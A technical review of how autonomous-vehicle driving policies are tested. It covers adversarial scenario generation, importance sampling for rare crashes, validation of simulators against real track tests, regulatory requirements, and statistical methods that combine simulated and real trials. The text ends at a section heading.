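Adversarial scenario generation usually starts from a recorded scene and changes how one of the other road users behaves. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator called CARS. At every step, CARS scores the surrounding vehicles by their motion relative to the ego vehicle. A vehicle becomes the adversary after scoring highest for five steps in a row. A diffusion model trained on logs generates the adversary's movements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model over many closed-loop runs, with rewards for closing in on the ego vehicle and for hitting it.

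Near misses can also guide a search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) made small changes to simulated runs that had nearly ended in failure and found about 2.3 times as many failures as a random search did.

### Why an optimiser finds the simulator's faults

A search for failures keeps any scenario that raises its reward, whether the cause is in the policy or in the simulator. Suppose 1 simulated merge in a million reveals a real fault in the policy, and 1 in 100,000 ends in a collision because of a fault in the simulator. A search that doesn't separate the two will find about ten false failures for every real one.

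Some faults are in the simulation software. *ICSFuzz* (2024) looks for bugs in the part of a driving simulator that detects collisions. Perhaps more often, the adversarial vehicles behave as no driver would. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows two earlier generators sending cars off the map. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues rewarded a network for making the ego vehicle crash and let it control the eight nearest vehicles. In one result, three of those vehicles together boxed the ego vehicle in.

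Failures found in one simulator often don't occur in another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. When the search used a single simulator, only 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%. But two simulators can share a fault, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a real-world test.

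Even repeating a test in the same simulator may give a different result. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites research by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one third of driving scenarios run in CARLA could pass or fail unpredictably.

Overall agreement between simulators can also mislead. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but only 1.7% of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators, so nearly all the matches were runs without a failure. In a cut-in test, six searches of about 600 runs each in the fast simulator found no failure that also occurred in the detailed one.

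SimFusion therefore learns to predict when the fast and detailed simulators will agree, and uses the fast one only then. It found about twice as many confirmed failures as a search of equal length in the detailed simulator alone, but it can miss failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 16% to 20% failed in the two test settings they report.

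### Filtering out useless crashes

The simplest filter limits how the adversary may move. Xiao and colleagues count a movement as infeasible if it involves acceleration or braking above 7 m/s², sideways acceleration above 3 m/s² or too sudden a change in acceleration. *SaFeR* (2026) also restricts the adversary to movements that are probable under a traffic model. Such limits can exclude dangerous movements that happen in real traffic. A driver making an emergency stop at 8 m/s² would exceed the braking limit, and people who cause crashes often do something improbable.

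Another way to filter crashes is to test whether a competent driver could have avoided them. Xiao and colleagues repeat the adversary's motion exactly but replace the policy with a reference driver based on the "careful and competent driver" in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. If the reference driver does not crash, they attribute the original crash to the policy. They applied this test to CARS and three other generators, using scenes from nuScenes.

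| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes therefore reveal little about the policy. The comparison favors CARS because Xiao and colleagues designed it around this criterion. Its share also depends on the reference driver, at 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with a third set of rules. At German roundabouts it fell to 57.5%. The reference driver can only brake along the ego's original path, so the test misses crashes that a competent driver would have avoided by steering. As in log replay, the adversary also cannot react when the reference driver brakes.

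Under a looser rule, almost every crash can count as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a crash avoidable if, at any instant, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. At 20 m/s, with braking at 6.5 m/s² and a margin of 1.5 metres, it needs about 32 metres of clear road to stop. Most cars have that much space at some point before a crash, including many whose drivers get no warning. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

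The most convincing check on a simulated failure is to repeat it with a real car on a test track. Robotic platforms can carry a dummy car or child and are low enough for the test car to drive over. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten trials using such platforms. The test cases came from a grid of risk levels rather than from simulated crashes, so the results do not show how often a simulated failure would recur on a track.

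For denser traffic, Liu and colleagues put a real car on an empty track and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The car ran the open-source driving software Autoware and crashed in various ways, much as it had in simulation. The test covered the real car's brakes, tyres and steering but not its perception, because the researchers gave it the virtual vehicles' exact positions. The virtual drivers could also be as unrealistic as before.

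### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

Importance sampling turns a search for danger into an estimate of the failure rate. Let $x$ be a complete encounter, $P(x)$ its real probability, and $I(x)$ equal to 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The developer draws encounters from a different distribution $q(x)$, in which dangerous ones are more common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

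$$F=\sum_x P(x)I(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

The last expression is an average over encounters drawn from $q$, so $n$ simulated runs give the estimate

$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

Each crash counts in proportion to its real frequency divided by its sampled frequency. The method works only if the sampling distribution $q$ gives some probability to every kind of crash that can really happen.

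Suppose a developer estimates from logs that a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 100,000 encounters. In simulation, 2% of these cut-ins end in a crash, and no other encounters do. The developer makes half of all simulated encounters dangerous cut-ins, so each crash gets a weight of $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$. In 10,000 runs there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is $100\times0.00002/10{,}000$, or 2 in 10 million encounters. Seeing 100 crashes without oversampling would take about 500 million runs.

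For longer drives, the weight is a product of one ratio per time step, and it can become as unstable as the weights in off-policy evaluation. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that this had limited many earlier methods to short scenes with few road users. In 2023, Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by having background vehicles drive normally except at selected moments, when one of them was made more likely to make a dangerous move. Every unaltered step contributes a ratio of 1, so the product stays manageable. A neural network learned when to intervene, using a reward that penalised variance in the final estimate. They trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of time steps.

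To measure a crash probability $p$ to within 30% at 90% confidence, ordinary simulation needs about $(1.645/0.3)^2/p\approx30/p$ runs. On a simulated two-lane motorway, $p$ was $1.58\times10^{-7}$ per 400-metre drive, so ordinary simulation would need about 190 million runs. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. When they tested a real car among virtual vehicles, they needed 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, instead of the 25 million and 21 million calculated for ordinary testing. Their largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from this comparison.

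Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million episodes of ordinary simulation and confirmed that the two methods agreed on the rate, types and severity of crashes. This is strong evidence that the weighting works. But they call their estimate unbiased because it has the same expected value as ordinary simulation, so any error in the simulated traffic affects both estimates.

In October 2026, Liu, Feng and colleagues applied this approach to Autoware in a simulated copy of the Mcity test site in Michigan. About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck at a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed it. Testing a car that crashes every 330 miles does not require importance sampling, since $30/p$ is only about 10,000 miles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method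 would work on a full driving system that is nearly as safe as a person. As on the track, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception, so the rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something.

### More runs around the wrong answer

In the cut-in example, 10,000 runs give a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 crashes per 10 million encounters. A million runs narrow it to about 1.96 to 2.04. But if dangerous cut-ins really occur in 3 of 100,000 encounters and 5% of them end in a crash, the true rate is 15 per 10 million, 7.5 times the estimate. The extra runs then make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

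The two errors need different corrections. If better logs show that cut-ins are three times as common as the developer thought, the developer can triple the weights and get 6 per 10 million without rerunning any simulations. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the simulated crash probability. Correcting it requires a better simulator, or real trials that measure the simulator's error.

### Fitting the exposure distribution

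To estimate how often each kind of cut-in occurs, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2. They recorded the distance and the difference in speed between the two cars at the start of each cut-in, then fitted a distribution to these values. The fit is well supported where examples are plentiful, but the most dangerous 1% consists of only about 117 cut-ins. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 cut-ins has only an 11% chance of appearing in a sample this size.

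Beyond the recorded examples, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the engineer chose. If a normal and a logistic distribution have the same mean and standard deviation, the normal curve predicts that 23 of 1,000 cut-ins will lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the logistic curve predicts 26. Beyond four standard deviations, the logistic curve predicts 22 times as many as the normal one, but a log of 1,000 cut-ins may well contain none that extreme to show which curve fits better. Logs that lack hard braking make the tail look even thinner.

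Crash statistics can also be used to calibrate how often rare events happen in simulation. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes simulated drivers who sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches real statistics. They assume that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so they keep each new probability between half and double the current one, then simulate again and repeat.

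The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the researchers tuned it to crash statistics and a correct total can result from two errors that cancel out. For example, if human drivers crash in 6% of dangerous cut-ins, and these occur in 1 of 100,000 encounters, there are 6 crashes per 10 million encounters. The rate is the same if they crash in 2% of cut-ins that occur in 3 of 100,000 encounters. But a policy that crashes in 5% of cut-ins would have 5 crashes per 10 million encounters in the first case and 15 in the second.

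### Bounds on the exposure

Instead of trusting one distribution, a developer can calculate the failure rate over a range of plausible ones. If no encounter is really more than $\Gamma$ times as common as the fitted distribution $\hat P$ implies, then

$$F\le\Gamma\sum_x\hat P(x)I(x)$$

With $\Gamma=3$, the estimate of 2 per 10 million becomes an upper bound of 6. The true rate in the example, 15, is above this bound because the bound covers errors in exposure but not in the simulated crash probability. If 1 to 4 cut-ins occur per 100,000 encounters and 1% to 6% of them end in a crash, the rate is between 1 and 24 per 10 million. This range includes the true rate but may be too wide to decide whether to release the policy.

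These bounds depend on the developer choosing wide enough ranges, but the data needed to justify that choice are missing. The bounds also cannot account for a situation to which the fitted distribution assigns zero probability, since multiplying zero by $\Gamma$ still gives zero.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so engineers can use them to estimate the crash rate. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road. Extreme-value models go further and extrapolate from the severity of near misses. Say a near miss is an encounter in which the gap between two cars falls below 2 metres, and let $z$ be how far below. A standard model for the share of near misses that go beyond $z$ is

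$$\Pr(Z>z)=\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ controls how quickly the tail thins out. A crash corresponds to $z=2$ metres. With $\sigma=0.4$ metres, the model predicts that 0.10% of near misses become crashes if $\xi=-0.1$, 0.67% as $\xi$ approaches zero, and 1.7% if $\xi=0.1$. With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so one standard error either way changes the predicted crash rate by a factor of about 18 in total.

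The method assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the recorded near misses. This is reasonable for a car that brakes slightly too late, but not for one that fails to detect a pedestrian and never brakes, because near misses caused by late braking provide no evidence about how often cars fail to detect pedestrians.

### Measuring how much the tests cover

Coverage measures describe how well a set of tests represents the situations a policy may face. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 test cases from a large US study of everyday driving. The pool contained 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long and described by 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle. Their method spreads the chosen cases across the pool to include unusual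 ones, then weights them so that together they match the pool's distribution.

This makes good use of a small number of tests, but it assumes that the pool contains the situations that matter and that the 48 numbers capture what makes them difficult. Ninety crashes are few for that purpose, and Qian and colleagues left out single-vehicle crashes. If the radar data describe only other vehicles, the numbers would also be the same whether there was a child at the kerb or the pavement was empty.

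Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to coverage. They assume that a policy that passes one test will also pass similar tests, and they treat fewer tests as similar when the situation is riskier. Under this assumption, they chose 36 cut-in tests to reach 95% confidence. But the roundabout bug they found in Autoware appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. A test with the vehicles placed slightly differently could have passed, and the method would then have counted the faulty position as covered.

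## Checking a simulator against real tests

Searching for failures and estimating how often they happen both depend on the simulator giving the right result for each run. Developers check this with paired tests, in which the same situation runs once in reality and once in simulation. No simulator is accurate for every purpose, so developers have to check it for a particular use.

### Setting the tolerance first

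Suppose a developer uses simulation to check whether a policy leaves at least 5 metres to the car behind when it merges. The smallest gap during the merge matters, and the realism of the images matters only if it changes that gap.

The developer then decides how large an error is acceptable. An error of 1 metre will rarely change the verdict if the policy normally leaves 9 metres, but often will if it normally leaves 5.5. The developer has to set this tolerance before seeing any results, because almost any simulator can meet a tolerance chosen afterwards.

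Next come the paired tests, with the same software version, starting positions and speeds on both sides. Say that in ten merges on a test track the simulated gap is on average 0.6 metres longer than the real one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the simulator will overstate the gap in the next merge of this kind by less than

$$0.6+1.83\times0.5\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}\approx1.6\text{ metres}$$

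with 95% confidence (1.83 is the standard statistical factor for ten tests). If the tolerance was 2 metres, the simulator passes, but the developer should require a simulated gap of 6.6 metres instead of 5. The result also applies only to similar merges. Ten tests on dry asphalt at 70 km/h do not justify using the simulator for rain or for 110 km/h.

*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes an early check of this kind at Volvo Cars. The researchers ran the same driving software in Volvo's simulator and in a real car on a test track. Depending on the scenario, the car approached a stationary target, met a vehicle cutting in, or followed a vehicle that swerved away to reveal a stationary one. The other vehicle was a soft dummy on a self-propelled platform. They ran each scenario five times on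 the track. They then matched the simulated car's speed and sensor range to the track runs and compared how the two cars reacted after detecting the target.

The study compared the real and simulated signals over time using their Pearson correlation and the relative error, which is the root-mean-square difference divided by the root-mean-square size of the real signal. In the study's terms, a correlation above 0.7 is high and a relative error above 30% is poor. In one of the swerving runs, the distance to the target had a correlation of 0.79 and a relative error of 44%, so the same run counts as both highly correlated and poorly reproduced. Correlation is a lenient measure here because the distance shrinks in any simulator as the car approaches the target.

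Fei and colleagues attribute the worst figures to two track runs that went badly. Track runs of the same scenario differ, so a simulator cannot match all of them more closely than they match each other. Only four of the five runs in the swerving scenario were good enough to analyse. Averaging those four brought the distance error down to 14%, but it also hid the 44% error in one of them.

The simulated sensors reported every object in view without error, and the researchers tuned the sensors' range on the same track runs they later used for the comparison. The study therefore tests planning and braking after detection and provides almost no evidence about detection itself.

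### When every part passes

Developers can also check a simulator in parts, by comparing simulated laser returns with real ones, simulated braking with braking on a track, and simulated drivers with logs of real drivers. This costs less than testing the whole system together and shows where an error comes from. But parts that are each accurate enough on their own can still produce the wrong outcome when combined.

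Take a car that drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and a tolerance of 10% for every part:

| | Simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it detects the obstacle | 50 m | 46 m |
| Delay before it brakes | 0.50 s | 0.54 s |
| Deceleration | 6.0 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 43.3 m | 47.2 m |
| Outcome | Stops 6.7 m short | Hits the obstacle at 3.6 m/s |

All three parts pass. With any one of these errors alone, the real car would still have stopped in time. In a longer test, such errors would also affect the car's later decisions.

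Testing only the whole loop has the opposite weakness, since errors can cancel out. If a sensor model detects obstacles 5 metres too early and a brake model overestimates the stopping distance from 20 m/s by 5 metres, the simulated vehicle still stops in the right place. At 30 m/s the braking error grows to about 11 metres, and the sensor error no longer offsets it. Developers therefore need to test the component models separately as well as the whole loop.

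### From software alone to the open road

Between a pure simulation and a public road there are several settings that combine real and simulated parts.

| Setting | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software | Sensors, car and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some of the car's hardware, such as its computer | Everything else |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software and a moving car | Sensor data and surroundings |
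| Mixed reality | Software, car, sensors and location | Selected objects, added to the real sensor data |
| Test track | Everything, but dummies or instructed drivers replace ordinary road users | None |
| Public road | Everything | None |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the car drives on an empty track while a tracking system measures its position. The simulator puts a virtual copy of the car in the same position and calculates what its sensors would detect there. The driving software receives this simulated data and sends its commands to the real car, whose movement updates the virtual copy. In a mixed-reality test, the car's camera films the real track, and the simulator adds only an obstacle or another vehicle to the image.

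In *Closing Sim2Real Gaps*, Arango, Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues (2026) use a vehicle-in-the-loop stage between the CARLA simulator and real driving. At each stage they adjust the settings of both the simulator and the driving software. They measure agreement by shifting one signal in time until it best matches the other. Used alone, such a measure would not detect a constant delay, yet a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes half a second late goes another 10 metres before it starts to slow.

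### One small car in four settings

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same tests in four settings: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real. Their vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small model car, fitted with a camera and a depth sensor that reaches 5 metres. It drove around indoor tracks a few metres across, and motion-capture cameras recorded its position to within a millimetre.

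Two driving systems had to stay in lane and avoid obstacles. The end-to-end system is a neural network, trained on about 180,000 real images from the first room, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system finds obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. The easy course had its obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room with a new background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

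| System and course | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

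On the easy course, all four settings agreed, so a developer who had tested only there would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. On the hard course, the simulator gave five false alarms for the end-to-end system and missed four failures of the modular one.

The vehicle-in-the-loop results show that correcting one part of a simulation can leave the overall result wrong. Given the same steering commands, the fully simulated car turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. Using the real car removed that error, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs because it was receiving simulated images. The modular system failed two of eight runs, which looks closer to reality than no failures, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the real tests.

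Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then succeeded in all eight runs, both in reality and in simulation. The real failures therefore came from detecting obstacles late or badly, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner than the real sensor's.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row. I would put more weight on the end-to-end rows than on the modular one, because 4 failures in 8 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. If the real and simulated settings were equally hard, the gap between 4 real failures in 8 and none in simulation would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the gap between 5 in 5 and 0 in 5 less than 1% of the time. Mixed reality also had errors, since when the simulator drew two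 obstacles 1.6 metres away, their outlines and those of the real obstacles shared only 29% of their combined area.

The gap may have been wider because the car was a toy, the courses were simple and the simulator's graphics were not photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect the same kinds of error in full-scale cars and industrial simulators, though of different sizes. They suggest using software alone for broad coverage and repeating the critical cases with a real vehicle.

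### What ordinary driving leaves unchecked

A simulator's accuracy matters most in crashes, where developers are least able to check it. Some errors have no effect until a car reaches its limits. Suppose a simulator uses a tyre friction coefficient of 0.9 and the real value is 0.7. Braking gently at 3 m/s² needs a coefficient of only about 0.3, so the simulated and real cars stop in the same distance, and thousands of ordinary stops would not reveal the error. In an emergency stop from 20 m/s, however, the simulated car needs 22.7 metres and the real one needs 29.1.

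Developers can run only a small number of emergency braking tests on a track. If the simulator gives the same pass-or-fail result as the track in all of 15 tests, it could still be wrong in up to 18% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Developers also can't stage emergencies with people who don't know they are in a test. They can use dummies, but a dummy follows its programmed path whatever the car does, so track tests can check the simulated car but not the simulated drivers and pedestrians.

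### A new policy in an old simulator

An unchanged simulator that passed its check with one policy can fail with the next. Suppose the old policy merged only into gaps of at least 20 metres, and all the paired tests used such gaps. The new policy also accepts gaps of 10 metres, so its results in simulation depend on how the simulated driver behind reacts at close range, which none of the tests covered. Policies that process images differently can also be sensitive to different flaws in them, which is why AETHER's limit on how far the ego vehicle may stray differs between planners.

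Developers can detect part of this problem automatically by recording the range of speeds, gaps and decelerations that the paired tests covered, then measuring how much of the new policy's simulated driving falls outside it. If a tenth of its merges fall outside that range, those merges need new paired tests before they can count as evidence. This check won't detect a change in how the policy uses its images, so a few of the old paired tests are also worth repeating.

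### What regulators ask for

A manufacturer in the EU needs official approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) accepts simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to:

- state the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limits
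- find out which of its settings affect the results most
- compare it with real tests on measures such as detection rate, speed or time to collision
- estimate the uncertainty in its results and add a safety margin where needed

The outcome is an "envelope" within which the simulator can support the approval. The process is close to the procedure above but has two weak points. The regulation lets a manufacturer validate "one or more" of the sensor models, the vehicle model and the integrated system, so on a literal reading, checking only the parts may be enough. The validation scenarios should also ensure that the simulator will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", which no set of paired tests can establish.

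The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and may run physical tests of the complete simulator. The manufacturer justifies the tolerance and sets the threshold for agreement. It must document every release of the simulator, though it may carry over results from earlier assessments. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change these simulation requirements. It requires the authority to set pass and fail criteria for the performance of cars that park themselves, but not for the simulator's accuracy.

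The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) develops the UN's vehicle rules, and its members and partners extend well beyond Europe. Its 2024 guidelines on automated driving combine simulation with audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. A July 2024 draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), began turning them into binding provisions on the credibility of simulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UNECE forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026.

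One of the two texts is a global technical regulation, which suits countries without an approval system, such as the United States. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments until the end of January 2027 to object to the UN Regulation, which will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

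According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, says that simulators must be credible and that users must understand their limits. Authorities can run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation that would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can do (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). An authority that used only virtual tests would be checking one simulation with another. Guidance on what evidence will satisfy the rules was still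 in draft when it went to UNECE's September session (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)).

The United States has no federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation to help decide the US position and any domestic action. The United States has since endorsed the regulation, according to a UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The endorsement obliges the government to consider the rule, but not to adopt it. NHTSA also collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles and, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), has been seeking to ease regulations for manufacturers.

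In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no accuracy requirement for simulators and leaves the details of what evidence is needed to later regulations and guidance. An earlier British project on validating simulators favoured combining virtual and physical tests of chosen scenarios over driving long distances (Zenzic, 2022).

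| | Evidence | Who checks it | Who sets the simulator's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2022 regulation | Documents, simulation and physical tests | Approval authority | Manufacturer, with a justification |
| UN Regulation, not yet in force | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | Approval authority | Manufacturer, within its safety case |
| US, federal | Self-certification, then incident reports | Manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | Manufacturer, with no federal review before sale |
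| Britain, 2024 Act | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Government | Not set in the Act |

### Who should set the threshold?

The EU regulation leaves the threshold open on the grounds that automated driving systems and simulators differ too much for one detailed standard. A half-metre error hardly matters when a car is 50 metres behind another on a motorway, but it matters a great deal in a car park. A fixed number would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others, and developers might tune their simulators to meet it without making them more accurate elsewhere. Another reason to leave the threshold open is that the developer knows the simulator best.

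The developer also has the most to gain from a generous threshold. In the same merge test, one manufacturer could allow an error of 0.5 metres and another 2 metres. Both could justify their choice in writing and win approval, and nobody outside could compare their results. An authority with few simulation specialists may struggle to challenge a long technical file, and the EU regulation does not require it to run any tests of its own.

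An authority could answer much of this objection while keeping most of the flexibility. It could require the manufacturer to register the tolerance and its justification in advance, then choose some of the paired tests itself, without telling the manufacturer which ones. The manufacturer could no longer loosen the tolerance after a poor result or tune the simulator to the test scenarios. The authority would still need engineers who understand both the simulator and the merge to judge whether a 2-metre tolerance was reasonable.

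## Combining simulated and real trials in one estimate

Paired tests can show whether a simulator is accurate enough to use, and they can also correct its results. A developer can run thousands of cases in simulation, run a random few of them in reality as well, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. The corrected average can be a sound estimate of real performance even if the simulator is badly biased.

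### Correcting the average error

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a robot arm picks up a mug. It runs 1,000 simulated attempts, of which 80% succeed. It also runs 50 other cases both in simulation and on the real arm:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 30 | 2 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

In these pairs, the simulated arm succeeded 76% of the time and the real arm 64%, so the simulated rate was 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from 80% gives an estimate of 68%.

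In general, let $F_i$ be the real score and $G_i$ the simulated score in each of $n$ pairs, and let $G'_j$ be the scores in $k$ extra simulations. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-G_i)$$

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and they also use it to combine a few hand-checked labels with many machine predictions. It is the basis of SureSim, which Badithela and colleagues developed for robot arms.

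The estimate is 68% rather than 64% because the simulated arm did worse on the paired cases (76%) than on the others (80%). The 50 paired cases were therefore probably a little harder than usual, and the formula adds the 4-point difference to correct for this.

A constant error in the simulator cancels out, however large it is. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the best simulator for SureSim is one whose error is the same in every trial. Errors that vary from case to case do not cancel, and in the mug example they vary so much that adding the simulated trials only reduces the standard error from 6.8 points, for the 50 real trials alone, to 6.2.

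### How many real trials a pair is worth

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use control variates, an older technique that gives the simulated scores an adjustable weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the previous formula, and $\beta=0$ ignores the simulations. For any weight fixed in advance, the simulated terms cancel on average, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance. Because the pairs and the extra simulations are independent, the variance is

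$$\frac1n\left[\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\right]+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\beta^*=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)=\mathrm{Var}(F)\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{n+k}\right)$$

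where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Extra simulations shrink only the last term. The term with $1-r^2$ is the variation in real results that the simulator does not predict, and only more real trials reduce it.

In the mug example, $r$ is 0.55 and the best weight is about 0.59. The estimate becomes 66%, with a standard error of 5.7 points, so the 50 pairs are worth about 71 real trials. For 100 pairs, the formula gives these values:

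| Correlation $r$ | Worth in real trials, 9,900 extra simulations | Worth in real trials, unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 3,367 | 5,025 |

When the correlation $r$ is 0.7, even unlimited extra simulations make the estimate from the pairs only as precise as one from slightly less than twice as many real trials. Luo and colleagues also calculate how to divide a budget between real and simulated trials. If a real trial costs 100 times as much as a simulated one and $r$ is 0.7, the best mix is about nine extra simulations per pair.

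This $r$ compares individual cases run with one policy, but most published correlations for robot simulators compare average success rates. For example, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.78 between success rates in a video world model and on real robots. Such a figure cannot go into the formula, because a simulator can rank policies or tasks well without predicting which of one policy's attempts will fail.

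### Sim2Val on cars and a robot dog

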